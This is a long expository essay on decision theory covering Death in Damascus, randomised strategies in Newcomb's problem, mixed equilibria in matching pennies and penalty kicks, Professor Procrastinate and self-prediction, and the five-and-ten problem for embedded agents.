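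In the second case, the keeper is just as successful, but he chooses a side when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu hopes most people will agree that the gadget now has no benefit and still leaves a scar. Ahmed's Death wrote in his appointment book long ago, so he resembles the second keeper. Lu thinks people want to buy the toss because they have the first keeper in mind.

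But if the second keeper stops 99% of ordinary kicks, kickers who use the gadget will score about half the time, and kickers who don't will almost never score. Anyone persuaded by the survival figures in Damascus will find these scoring rates just as persuasive. Lu accepts that causal theorists would do badly if the problem were genuine, but replies that rationality only requires making the best of the available options.

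### Functional decision theory's reason to pay

Soares and Levinstein think the causal theorist overlooks a non-causal dependence. Death predicts the man's choice by running a copy, or near copy, of the man's decision procedure, and two runs of one procedure on the same input give the same output. Under their functional decision theory, an agent should ask what would happen if its procedure produced a given output everywhere it runs, including inside the predictor.

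If the output is "stay", Death is in Damascus, and if it is "flee", Death is in Aleppo, so the man dies either way. If it is "buy the coin", Death knows he will buy it but not how it will land, and the man survives half the time. The three outputs are worth $0, $0 and $499, so the functional decision theorist buys the coin and would do so at any price below $500.

The coin is valuable only because Death cannot predict how it will land. Without the merchant, and with a journey that costs $1, the functional decision theorist stays in Damascus, since he will die in either city and staying saves the dollar. A causal theorist who deliberates to equilibrium ends up 50.05% confident of staying. If he then decides by a mental coin toss with those odds, which Death can foresee, almost half the time he pays for the journey and dies in Aleppo.

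Evidential decision theory gives the same advice in both versions, but Soares and Levinstein think it does so for the wrong reason. They describe a homeowner who gets a letter from an honest and accurate predictor. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and the homeowner will pay $1,000, or the house has termites and the homeowner won't pay. The evidential decision theorist pays because paying is evidence that the house has no termites, even though it can't affect whether the house has them. The functional decision theorist refuses, because the output of the decision procedure influences whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

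The theory needs an account of what would follow if a mathematical function gave a different output from the one it actually gives, and of how similar two procedures must be to count as the same. Soares and Levinstein say that nobody has worked out either, which leaves a large gap in the theory. The Damascus cases avoid the problem because they stipulate how Death's prediction depends on the man's choice.

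### Newcomb's problem with a coin

Unlike the man in Damascus, who wants to be unpredictable, the agent in Newcomb's problem wants the predictor to expect one-boxing, but a coin may still help. *Cheating Omega*, a post on LessWrong, proposes tossing two quantum coins and taking both boxes only if both land tails. The agent then one-boxes with a probability of 75%, so a predictor that can't foresee the tosses does best to predict one-boxing and put the million in the opaque box. The agent then gets $1,000,000 three times in four and $1,001,000 otherwise, an average of $1,000,250.

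Whether this works depends on how the predictor responds to randomisers. Let p be the probability with which the agent takes only the opaque box, and F(p) the probability that the predictor fills the box for such an agent. If the predictor knows nothing about the draw itself, the average payoff is

$1,000,000 × F(p) + $1,000 × (1 − p).

Three predictors respond differently to an agent who randomises. The first fills the box whenever the agent is more likely than not to one-box. The second fills it with probability equal to the agent's probability of one-boxing, so F(p) = p. The third leaves it empty for anyone who randomises, as Nozick stipulated in a note to the original paper.

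| Probability of one-boxing | Fills if one-boxing is likelier | Fills with probability p | Leaves it empty for randomisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | $1,000,250 | $750,250 | $250 |
| 0.51 | $1,000,490 | $510,490 | $490 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Against the first predictor, the payoff rises as p falls towards 0.5, then drops by a million dollars when p reaches 0.5. The agent can get arbitrarily close to $1,000,500 but never reach it, so no policy is best. Randomising can still beat one-boxing when the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor reverses its prediction 1% of the time, the two coins yield $990,250 on average, $250 more than always one-boxing.

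Against the second predictor, the payoff is $1,000 + $999,000 × p. This is linear in p, so no mixture can beat the better of the two pure choices, which here is one-boxing (p = 1). Each percentage point of probability moved from one-boxing to two-boxing gains the agent $10 from the transparent box but loses $10,000 from the opaque one.

A commenter on the post proposed a rule close to Nozick's, under which the box stays empty unless the agent one-boxes with probability 1. The author objected that nobody can be that reliable, if only because they might die first. The commenter then offered a threshold of 99.95%, under which an agent can still gain by randomising, but less than 50 cents.

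In general, randomising helps where F is flat, because the agent can take the transparent box more often without making the million less likely. It stops helping once an extra percentage point of one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.001 percentage points. A fair coin helped in the uneven Damascus case because the payoff curve peaked in the middle.

Calling a predictor reliable therefore doesn't settle what an agent with a coin should do. Wolpert and Benford (2010) make a similar point about the problem without coins in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, arguing that the two standard answers assume different probabilistic links between the choice and the prediction.

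A causal decision theorist still takes both boxes against all three predictors, so neither always one-boxing nor any mixture of one-boxing and two-boxing is ratifiable. The post's argument depends on the agent having committed to the coins beforehand.

Minimising regret leads to the same choice as causal decision theory. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent that one-boxes with probability p gets an average reward of 1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4. This is the average if one-boxing yields 1/4 + p/2 and two-boxing yields p/4 more. The average rises with p, from 1/4 at p = 0 to 3/4 at p = 1. But regret, measured against the better action under the agent's own policy, is zero only at p = 0, so an agent that minimises regret always two-boxes and gets the lowest average reward available.

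The coin toss must also be one the predictor can't reproduce. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes an agent who can pay $1 for one of two boxes or take neither, after a predictor has run a simulated copy of the agent. Each box contains $3 unless the copy chose it, in which case it is empty. If the agent and the copy toss separate coins to pick a box, the agent finds money half the time and gains 50 cents on average. If their coins always land the same way, the agent always opens an empty box and loses $1, so the best policy is to take neither. Even then, a causal theorist won't settle on taking neither, because whatever the copy is likely to do, the box it is less likely to choose contains at least $1.50 on average, which is more than the $1 price.

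### Matching pennies and real penalty kicks

The predictors so far have fixed habits, but an opponent in a game chooses how to respond. The textbook chapter *16.3 Mixed Strategies* uses matching pennies, in which two players, Row and Column, each show heads or tails. Row wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If Column shows heads with probability p, Row's expected winnings are 2p − 1 from showing heads and 1 − 2p from showing tails. No pair of definite moves is stable, because the loser would always want to switch. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone, and Zollman notes that many games have one only if the players may choose their moves at random. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player tosses a fair coin.

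If Column tosses a coin, Row can toss one too but doesn't need to, as in rock-paper-scissors. The reason to toss is that Column might find out what Row is going to do. If Row always shows heads and Column notices, Row loses 1 every time, while a fair coin averages 0 against anyone who can't foresee the toss.

The equilibrium probabilities also don't favour the better-paid action, whereas a sampler's would. Suppose a match on heads pays Row 3 instead of 1, while Column's payoffs stay the same. Row must still show heads half the time, because otherwise Column would prefer one side. Column's probability of heads falls to 1/3, which makes Row indifferent between heads and tails again.

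Football penalties offer a test of the theory. If kickers mix as it predicts, every direction they use should be equally likely to produce a goal, since otherwise they would use the best one more often. *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous* (Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose, 2002) examined 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues. Kickers scored on 77% of shots to their natural side (the left for a right-footed player), 70% to the other side and 81% down the middle. With so few kicks, differences this large could easily be due to chance, and the study found the players' behaviour broadly consistent with equilibrium.

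The keepers, unlike Lu's, had hardly any idea where the ball was going. They dived to the kicker's natural side on 57% of the shots that went there and 55% of the shots that went to the opposite side. Professionals with years of practice may be unusually good at this game. Friedman and Zhao (2021), in *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*, write that the empirical relevance of mixed equilibria has always been questionable.

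### Hibbard's agent with a private random action

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) treats repeated matching pennies between deterministic programs as an arms race. A program with enough computing power to learn an accurate model of its opponent can predict every move and always win. In Hibbard's experiments, two programs learned to predict each other's moves using lookup tables that grew when they won and shrank when they lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered. The contest became stable when the programs made random moves more often.

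A program that only maximises expected utility may not discover this remedy. If it has learned that it loses whether it shows heads or tails, it values both actions at 0 and has no reason to prefer either. Hibbard therefore adds "choose at random" to the list of actions. The agent keeps a private record of which past actions it drew at random, while the environment receives only the actions themselves. From that record it learns a model of how well its own choices have turned out, which treats all random draws as the same action, whichever move came up. In matching pennies, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the model would value heads at 0, tails at 0 and the random action at 1/2. The agent would then randomise because that maximises its expected utility.

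The draw resembles Thompson sampling. The agent draws one possible value for each ordinary action and takes the action with the highest drawn value. Hibbard weights each value's probability by the value itself, so that a small chance of a large payoff isn't overlooked. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the draw for any action that might win is always 1, so heads and tails tie, and the tie makes the random action a fair coin toss.

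The weighting can also cause problems in other cases. Suppose one action yields 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another always yields 2. The first action's draw is always 10, so the "random" action always selects the first action, although that action is worth only 1 on average. If the agent is certain that every ordinary action is worth 0, the formula divides zero by zero, so that case needs a separate rule.

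The agent needs a source of truly random numbers that others can't observe, and Hibbard calls its situation hopeless if it has nothing private. He therefore sets Newcomb's problem aside, since a nearly infallible predictor isn't relevant to agents in our universe. He also thinks the special action may be unnecessary, because a capable agent might work out for itself that it should find a source of random numbers and keep them secret.

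### When one player can simulate the other

Keeping one's next move secret helps in matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but it can hurt the player whose move is secret when both could gain from trust. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Bob sends a robot to ask Alice for a loan of $100,000. If Alice trusts the robot and it cooperates, each of them makes $20,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 to Bob, and if she walks out, both get nothing. Bob does better by defecting whenever Alice trusts him, so in the only equilibrium she walks out.

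Alice can now pay $2,000 to simulate the robot first. If the simulation reveals exactly what the robot will do, the game has an equilibrium in which both profit. With these payoffs, Bob sends a defecting robot 2% of the time, and Alice simulates 80% of the time and trusts blindly otherwise. On average, she makes $17,600 and he makes $20,000.

If the robot has a private source of randomness, the simulation reveals only its probabilities. Bob is then tempted to replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it. He can lower the rate to 83.3%, where Alice gains nothing on average by trusting the robot. But then she can't recover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate, and both get nothing, as in the original game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't help in any game where the robot sees Alice's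 move before acting.

It can help if Alice has a safer way to trust the robot. Suppose she can register the business somewhere with higher taxes and more secure banks, without the robot noticing. She and Bob then make $10,000 each if the robot cooperates, and she loses only $25,000 to Bob if it defects. Bob can now lower the robot's cooperation rate only to about 88.2%, because below that Alice would choose the safer arrangement after simulating. At that rate, full trust is worth about $5,900 to her, more than the simulation costs. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends this robot 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise takes the safer arrangement. On average, she makes about $3,400 and he makes about $17,200.

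Sometimes both players are better off if the simulation reveals only probabilities. In an example from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Alice can cooperate with Bob, which earns them 100 each, or try to guess his password and steal his profits, which earns her 200 if she succeeds and −999 if she fails. If a low-cost simulation showed her Bob's exact choice, she would have the password. If it showed only his probabilities, she would learn that he had picked the password at random, and she would do better to cooperate.

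## The reviewer who expects to procrastinate: may an agent predict its own choice?

In Damascus and in Newcomb's problem, someone else predicts what the agent will do. An agent may also need to predict itself, because the value of what it does now can depend on what it will do later. The usual example is Professor Procrastinate, whom Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites the professor to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is for him to accept and write the review. But *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019) explains that if he accepts, he will keep putting the task off and the book will get no review, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, the editor will find someone almost as good.

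Nothing will prevent the professor from writing the review. If he doesn't write it, that will be his own free choice. Should he accept?

### What he would do and what he could do

Actualists think he should decline, because they judge each reply by what would actually follow from it. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 paper by Holly Goldman and defines both views. On a simple version of actualism, you ought to do something if you can do it and the result would be better than if you did anything else. On possibilism, you ought to do it if it belongs to the best series of acts you can perform over the rest of your life.

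Both views have awkward consequences. Possibilism requires the professor to give the reply that will lead to the worst outcome, and actualism lets him off a duty because he would neglect it. Actualism also seems to give him duties he can't fulfil together. He ought to decline, but he also ought to accept and write, since that is the best complete course of action open to him.

Jackson and Pargetter, quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), answer that he can still do everything he ought to do. His only reason to decline was that he wouldn't write the review after accepting, and that would be false if he did accept and write it. The logic is sound, but it doesn't help a professor who is about to reply and is sure that he won't write the review.

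*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) separates the question of how to evaluate options from that of which options to compare. If the professor compares "accept" with "decline", he has to predict whether he will write the review, whereas writing it is part of what he is choosing when he compares "accept and write" with "decline".

### A professor who samples

Say that accepting and writing is worth 10, accepting and not writing 2, and declining 9. If w is the probability that the professor will write once he has accepted, accepting is worth

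10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w.

Accepting is worth more than 9 only if w is above 7/8. A professor who expects his later self to maximise should accept. One who expects his later self to follow the proportional rule puts w at 10/(10 + 2) = 5/6. Accepting is then worth 8.67, so he should decline.

| How the professor expects to choose later | Chance of writing | Value of accepting | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
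| As a maximiser | 1 | 10.00 | Accept |
| By the softmax rule, β = 1 | 0.9997 | 10.00 | Accept |
| By the proportional rule | 0.83 | 8.67 | Decline |
| By the softmax rule, β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 7.52 | Decline |
| He will certainly procrastinate | 0 | 2.00 | Decline |

A possibilist would tell him to accept in every row. That amounts to assuming that his later self will maximise, whatever the evidence.

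With the softmax rule, he should accept if β is above about 0.24. With the proportional rule, the answer again depends on where the zero of the scale lies. Subtracting 2 from all three utilities gives 8, 0 and 7. The rule then makes him certain to write, so he should accept. The forecast can also be wrong. A maximiser that underrates its later skill and expects to sample will decline, and will never find out that it would have written the review.

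### Would a sampler choose to remain one?

Suppose the professor has already accepted. He expects to follow the proportional rule when the time comes to write, but he judges that rule by its expected utility. Following it is worth 8.67 and maximising is worth 10, so having a maximiser with the same utilities take over would be worth 1.33 to him. Before he replies to the editor, it would be worth only 1, because he can get 9 by declining. If he also uses the proportional rule to choose his reply, he accepts with probability 0.49 and averages 8.84, so having a maximiser make both choices would be worth 1.16.

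The averaging argument gives a similar result for any agent that samples its actions and gives inferior ones some probability. If the agent evaluates its sampling rule by expected utility, it will prefer to stop using that rule.

The professor could instead use the proportional rule to decide whether to become a maximiser. At a price of 1, switching is worth 9 and staying a sampler is worth 8.67, so he has a 51% chance of switching. He can therefore become a maximiser through sampling alone. If the offer comes up ten times, the chance that he is still a sampler afterwards is below 0.1%, since a maximiser wouldn't pay to change back.

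The conclusion doesn't hold when the averaging argument fails. On the absent-minded driver's road, the proportional rule averages 1.30 per trip and a fixed action at most 1, so a sampling driver should refuse a deterministic replacement even if switching took no effort. A sampler may also have reason to refuse if a predictor would respond to the change, or if the sampler suspects that its utilities are badly wrong for the highest-scoring actions. A maximiser may also need more time to think than the improvement is worth.

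The professor may not need a replacement. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, mentions a side bet as one remedy, since it raises the stakes of finishing the review. Suppose a bookmaker sells him, for 5/6 of a unit, a bet that pays 1 if he writes. At a 5/6 chance of writing, the price looks fair. But the bet changes his later payoffs to 10.17 for writing and 1.17 for not writing, so the proportional rule now makes him write with a probability of 90%. Accepting the review with the bet is worth 9.24, more than declining.

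### Coping with a weakness or giving in to it

The philosopher Berislav Marušić argues that people who predict what they should be deciding treat the matter as if it were not up to them. White disagrees in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*. In White's example, you know that if you call your mother on Mother's Day, you will probably say something cruel. You can admit that this would be your choice and your fault, and still doubt that a resolution made now would last through the call. It seems right to send an email instead.

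Weighing the possible outcomes by their probabilities gives the same advice, but White thinks it permits too much in other cases. Pierre has learned a friend's secret and is bad at keeping secrets. Since he will almost certainly betray her sooner or later, he tells the secret now, when it will make him popular. Weighing the outcomes may support his choice, because a betrayal with some benefit is better than one with none. White objects that Pierre's wish to be popular was never a good enough reason to betray a friend, and that his unreliability doesn't make it one. But he might be justified in telling the secret now if he would otherwise tell it later and harm her more.

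White therefore proposes an "anti-opportunism constraint". People who expect to fall short may settle for second best, but only for reasons that wouldn't conflict with doing the best thing if they could rely on themselves to do it.

This can change the professor's answer. Suppose his review would be worth 10, a substitute's review 7, and the time he saves by not writing 2. Declining is then worth 7 + 2 = 9, as before. White's constraint excludes the saved time, because a reliable professor would have to set it aside. Counting only the reviews, a professor with a 5/6 chance of writing gets 8.33 in expectation by accepting and 7 by declining, so he should now accept. A professor who is sure to procrastinate gets 0 by accepting, so he may decline.

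White is less sure about another case. Patty is trying to quit smoking but keeps her last pack, because she will probably relapse and would then save $10. She isn't exploiting her weakness as Pierre does, but keeping the pack makes it harder to quit. White suspects that people should give more priority to acts that help them carry out their plans than expected value requires, but admits that expected value may be enough to explain the case. If throwing the pack away makes Patty even slightly more likely to quit, that may easily be worth more than $10.

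### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

So far the professor has been predicting a later choice while making an earlier one, which nearly everyone in this debate allows. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object only to assigning a probability to the choice one is making now, where, in Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction.

One of their arguments concerns bets. Suppose the professor trusts himself to write, so that accepting is worth 10 and declining 9. Someone offers him a bet that pays 1 if he accepts. He should buy it at any price below 1, because he can accept and collect. He should pay nothing for a bet that pays 1 if he declines, because he would have to give up the better option to win it. His fair betting prices are therefore 1 and 0. If these prices measure his beliefs, he is already certain that he will accept.

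Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that letting agents predict their own choices would make decision theory pointless. On his view, an option is open to you only if you regard it as a serious possibility that you will take it. A professor who is certain that he will accept has only one option left, so the advice to choose the best option rules nothing out. Levi therefore denies that a deliberating agent should assign probabilities to its own choices.

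In Spohn's version, a bet's odds don't matter to someone who controls the result. A bet on declining that costs 1 and pays 3 corresponds to a probability of 1/3, and one that costs 100 and pays 102 corresponds to 98%. Either bet gives the professor a net gain of 2 if she declines, which raises the value of declining from 9 to 11, so she should take either one and decline.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, concludes that the link between probabilities and betting rates is looser than these arguments require. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek says he is confident of falling asleep tonight, but would be much less confident after betting a million dollars on it, because the bet would keep him awake. Similarly, buying the side bet at odds of 83% raises the professor's chance of writing to 90%. Such a bet is a poor measure of his earlier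 belief about whether he would write, though he may still have had one.

Hájek also denies that being certain of what you will do leaves you with no other options. Someone who is certain to order the red wine can still order the white. And a rational agent need not be certain that it will choose rationally, or know in advance which choice is rational, because it deliberates to work that out. This is even clearer for a sampler, which knows that it may take the worse action.

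Levi could reply that a sampler controls its probabilities but not the result of the draw, so it can predict the draw like any other event. This reply saves the thesis but narrows it, because a proportional sampler could then predict its action at every step, and Levi's ban would apply only to whatever the sampler still has to decide.

### Are these probabilities any use?

Spohn also argues that probabilities for one's own acts serve no purpose in deciding what to do. To choose well, the professor needs to know what would follow from each reply and how much he would like the outcome, not how likely he is to give that reply. White's example is a person who is wondering whether to get up and thinks they will probably stay in bed. This prediction is no reason to stay in bed, and it is no reason to get up either, because if they got up because of it, the prediction would be false and the reason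 would be gone.

Joyce thinks that agents can have probabilities for their own choices, but agrees that "I will probably do it, so I should" is always a bad argument. Joyce argues that we can prevent this reasoning without banning the probabilities, because they cancel out when the agent calculates expected utilities. They can still affect a choice indirectly, as they do in the Damascus case.

Levi accepts the consequence that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. This is a serious drawback of the thesis, because a person could surely face a good predictor and would then have to do something.

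A forecast of one's own act can also matter for its own sake. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who enjoys proving predictions wrong. If he sees a prediction that he will do something with a probability of at least 50%, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. No machine that must show Bob its forecast can predict him correctly. The post concludes that free deliberation may limit prediction without ruling it out.

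Bob's rule has no fixed point, because it jumps from one act to the other at 50%. If he instead responded to a forecast of p for an act by doing it with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 50% would be correct. The machine could then give his probabilities accurately, but it couldn't predict which act he would choose.

### Gaps that do no harm

If Levi and Spohn are right, an agent's probabilities for its acts disappear when it starts deliberating and return when it finishes. Hájek finds this hard to reconcile with the usual Bayesian rule that beliefs change only in response to evidence. The agent would also lose its probabilities for some other events. If Hájek believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, he can't have a probability for her worrying while he is choosing between Iraq and Italy.

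Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common and harmless. An airport arrivals board shows no time while its flaps are turning. Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but is now considering new evidence. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, and she has no other figure yet. Much the same is true of an agent in the middle of a decision.

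Liu and Price trace the remaining disagreement to what the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you think about the weather, not your mind. Likewise, if someone asks what you are about to do, you think about what to do. Liu and Price imagine a guest whose landlady asks each morning whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to want it tomorrow. His forecasts are always wrong, so one morning she asks sarcastically whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it today. The guest hears these as the same question and answers both by deciding whether to have toast.

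On this middle view, a deliberating agent can know what it will do, but it gets this knowledge by deciding, not from evidence about itself. Liu and Price (2019) argue in a companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, that the quarrel with Joyce is largely about words. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, so his agents have probabilities for their acts. But he also says they may ignore evidence about what they are likely to do, which is close to what Levi wanted. In a reply to Hájek, Vavova similarly treats the thesis as a claim about what evidence a deliberating agent should take into account.

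How well the middle view fits a sampler depends on how the sampler works. Liu and Price describe two imaginary robots that choose at random between turning left and turning right. Partial Dice Head tosses an internal coin and can think about the coin while it is in the air, so it gives each direction a probability of 50%. Total Dice Head has no coin and tosses its own processor, so it can't think about anything until the processor lands. Only Total Dice Head has a gap, and the gap comes from its design rather than from choice as such.

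Hieronymi gives the best reason to doubt that even people must set aside evidence about what they will choose in order to decide. A trusted friend tells you that you will adopt the child, and you believe it, but you don't yet see the reasons clearly enough to decide. As you come to see them, you may well become more confident that your friend was right, and you don't have to forget the prediction to make the decision. Hieronymi distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that you can't influence. A genetic disease may have a 30% chance of developing whatever you do, so deciding to avoid it is pointless even though the outcome is uncertain. The adoption is certain only because you will decide on it, so you still have to decide.

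Hieronymi also advises the professor to decline. The professor's problem is that he can't count on himself to do what he now thinks best. Treating his later choice as predictable isn't the problem, since a reliable professor's later choice is predictable too.

### Agents that cannot predict themselves

Some agents may be unable to predict themselves even when they try. *The Ammann Hypothesis*, an online post that credits the idea to Nora Ammann, begins with a fox chasing a hare. The hare tries to be unpredictable, and the fox needs a larger brain than the hare's to predict it. The post claims that a simple mechanism can produce behaviour that only a much more complicated mechanism can predict, if the predictor can't see the simple mechanism's internal state.

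The example is a machine with two hidden states, A and B. At each step it stays where it is or moves to the other state, and it prints a 1 when it moves from B to A and a 0 otherwise. Suppose it moves half the time. An observer who sees a 1 knows that the machine is now in A. But after a 0 it could be in either state. After n zeros in a row, the probability that it is in B is n/(n + 1), so the probability that it prints a 1 next is half of that:

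| Zeros since the last 1 | Chance that the machine is in B | Chance that it prints a 1 next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The figures never repeat within a run of zeros. A perfect predictor of the same kind, with a separate state for each belief, would therefore need infinitely many states to predict a two-state machine.

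A commenter replied that this exaggerates the gap, because a predictor that can count needs to store only the number of zeros since the last 1. The post's author answered that some gap remains, and another commenter offered a better example. A hash function scrambles a text in a way that is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Anyone can write down a hash followed by its text, but someone who sees only the hash can hardly predict the text.

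The post suggests that a brain may predict the world, including its own behaviour, without seeing everything that produces that behaviour. Its acts would then look partly random to it, and it might say that a mysterious force chooses them and call this free will.

Being unable to predict our own choices may explain why they feel open before we make them, but it isn't a convincing account of free will. People can't predict their hiccups, and nobody thinks hiccups are free. Freedom doesn't seem to require unpredictability either, since in Hieronymi's cases a person can be certain of taking a job and still take it freely.

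The gap can still affect what an agent should do. Suppose a hidden but perfectly regular process makes the professor write five of every six reviews he accepts, and he can't predict which one he will skip. As far as he knows, he is a sampler with a 5/6 chance of writing, so he should decline every invitation, which is worth 9 each time. If he could see the process, he would decline only the invitation he was going to neglect, accept the other five, and average (5 × 10 + 9)/6 = 9.83.

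## The five-dollar and ten-dollar bills: an agent sure of its own choice

Levi worried that an agent who is certain what it will do has nothing left to choose between. A program that can reason about its own code may reach that certainty, and can then get even a trivial choice wrong. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant describe such a program choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It cares only about money, so it should take the $10 bill.

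The traveller choosing between two flights had a table with the outcome of each booking in each state. Anyone with such a table for the bills would take the ten. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. It has to work out the table from a description of the world that includes its own program, so it can also deduce its own choice.

### How a valid proof leads to the five

The agent in the example knows its own code and the code of its world, which simply pays out whichever bill the agent takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs about what each bill would bring. If it proves that the five pays more than the ten, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten by default. It seems that no such proof could exist. But consider the following statement, S:

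If the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0.

Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it, takes the five and gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if S has a proof, S is true.

The agent can go through this argument itself, since the argument uses only the two programs. It can therefore prove "if S has a proof, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, any system of logic that can prove this sentence, and is strong enough to reason about its own proofs, can also prove S. Such a system can thus prove the sentence only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because the sentence seems harmless and one would expect the system to be able to prove it for every statement. So S has a proof, and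 the agent finds it and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though it contains no mistake. S is true of an agent that takes the five, but so is "if the agent takes the ten, it gets a million dollars". The agent needed to know what would happen if it took the ten, and the "if" of logic doesn't express that. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the extra time allows the agent to find the proof.

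The default action makes the example slightly artificial. An agent could instead look for any proofs about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and act on what it finds. In this simple world it would take the ten, because the ordinary proofs are very short. But spurious proofs can also be short, and in a more complicated world the ordinary proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly do.

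People may have equally absurd beliefs about acts they know they won't perform. Someone who is sure of taking the ten might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the five." This belief does no harm because it is about the worse bill, whereas the agent's is about the better one.

### Dividing by zero

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs runs into a similar problem. Evidential decision theory values the ten by the formula

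EU(ten) = Σ u × P(the agent takes the ten and gets u) / P(the agent takes the ten), summed over all payoffs u.

If the agent is certain that it will take the five, both probabilities are 0, so the formula has no value. The program still has to assign some number, and any number below 5 makes it take the five, which confirms its forecast. "I will take the five" is therefore a fixed point, and so is "I will take the ten".

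*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) points out that the first fixed point is fragile. If the agent gives the ten a probability of one in a million, and its probabilities are otherwise perfect, the formula gives 10 × 0.000001 / 0.000001 = 10. The post therefore considers agents that might take either bill and lets their errors shrink to zero. In the limit, the agent takes the ten with certainty. Game theorists call this device a "trembling hand" and use it to rule out equilibria that depend on what players believe about moves nobody makes. A comment on the post describes a flaw in the version for three or more actions, which splits the choice into stages. At one stage, the agent may choose a payoff of 1/2 instead of 1, because it expects that it would respond to the better choice by taking 0 at an earlier stage.

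Real estimates contain errors, and dividing by a small probability magnifies them, as *Musings on Exploration* (2018) notes. Suppose the agent takes the ten with probability 0.001 but estimates the probability of "I take the ten and get $10" as 0.0005. This error of 0.0005 halves the estimated value of the ten to $5, so the two bills look equally good.

An agent that learns can also go wrong. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considers an agent that repeatedly chooses between the two bills. It gets its probabilities from a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. The inductor works like a betting market in which simple programs trade on the statements, prices serve as probabilities, and traders that bet well gain influence. As Garrabrant explains in *What would I do*, a claim about what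 a deterministic program outputs is itself a logical statement, so the market can also forecast the actions of the agent that relies on it.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It bets that taking the ten will pay badly, and the bet is cancelled if the agent doesn't take the ten. Its bets lower the estimated value of taking the ten, so the agent takes the five and the trader gets its stake back. The trader can repeat this in every later round without losing money.

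### Taking each bill some of the time

The standard fix is ε-exploration, which the ε-greedy learners in Damascus also used. Whatever the agent believes, it takes each bill with probability at least ε, so the formula no longer divides by zero, and the trader loses money whenever the agent explores. Garrabrant reports that the agent then learns to take the ten in all but about a fraction ε of rounds. It gets $5 less each time it takes the five, so exploring loses it up to $5ε per round on average.

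Either sampling rule might seem to serve the same purpose. In the table, each agent starts out believing that taking the five-dollar bill pays $5 and taking the ten-dollar bill pays nothing.

| Rule | Chance of taking the ten at first | Chance of taking it after learning what it pays | Average per round after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 0 | 1 | $10.00 |
| Exploration with ε = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | $9.95 |
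| Proportional rule | 0 | 0.67 | $8.33 |
| Softmax rule, β = 1 | 0.0067 | 0.9933 | $9.97 |

The maximiser and the proportional sampler never take the ten, so they never learn what it pays. The softmax sampler takes about 150 rounds on average to try it, and the explorer takes 100. If the agent instead falsely believed that taking the ten would cost it $10, the softmax sampler would need more than three million rounds, while the explorer would still need only 100.

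The agent must not be able to tell in advance when it will explore. Otherwise it could learn that taking the ten pays $10 on exploration rounds and still believe that it pays nothing on all other rounds. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

For agents that rely on proofs, this becomes the "chicken rule": if the agent proves it won't take an action, it takes that action at once. A proof of S no longer guarantees that the agent takes the five, because the chicken rule might make it take the ten and collect $10, so the agent can't prove the sentence that Löb's theorem requires. In *Decision Theory*, an online discussion of this part of *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant says that with enough time such an agent proves that the five pays $5 and the ten $10. Unlike ε-exploration, the rule never forces the agent to take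 a bad action as long as the agent's logic is consistent. A proof that it won't take the ten would make it take the ten, so the logic would have proved something false.

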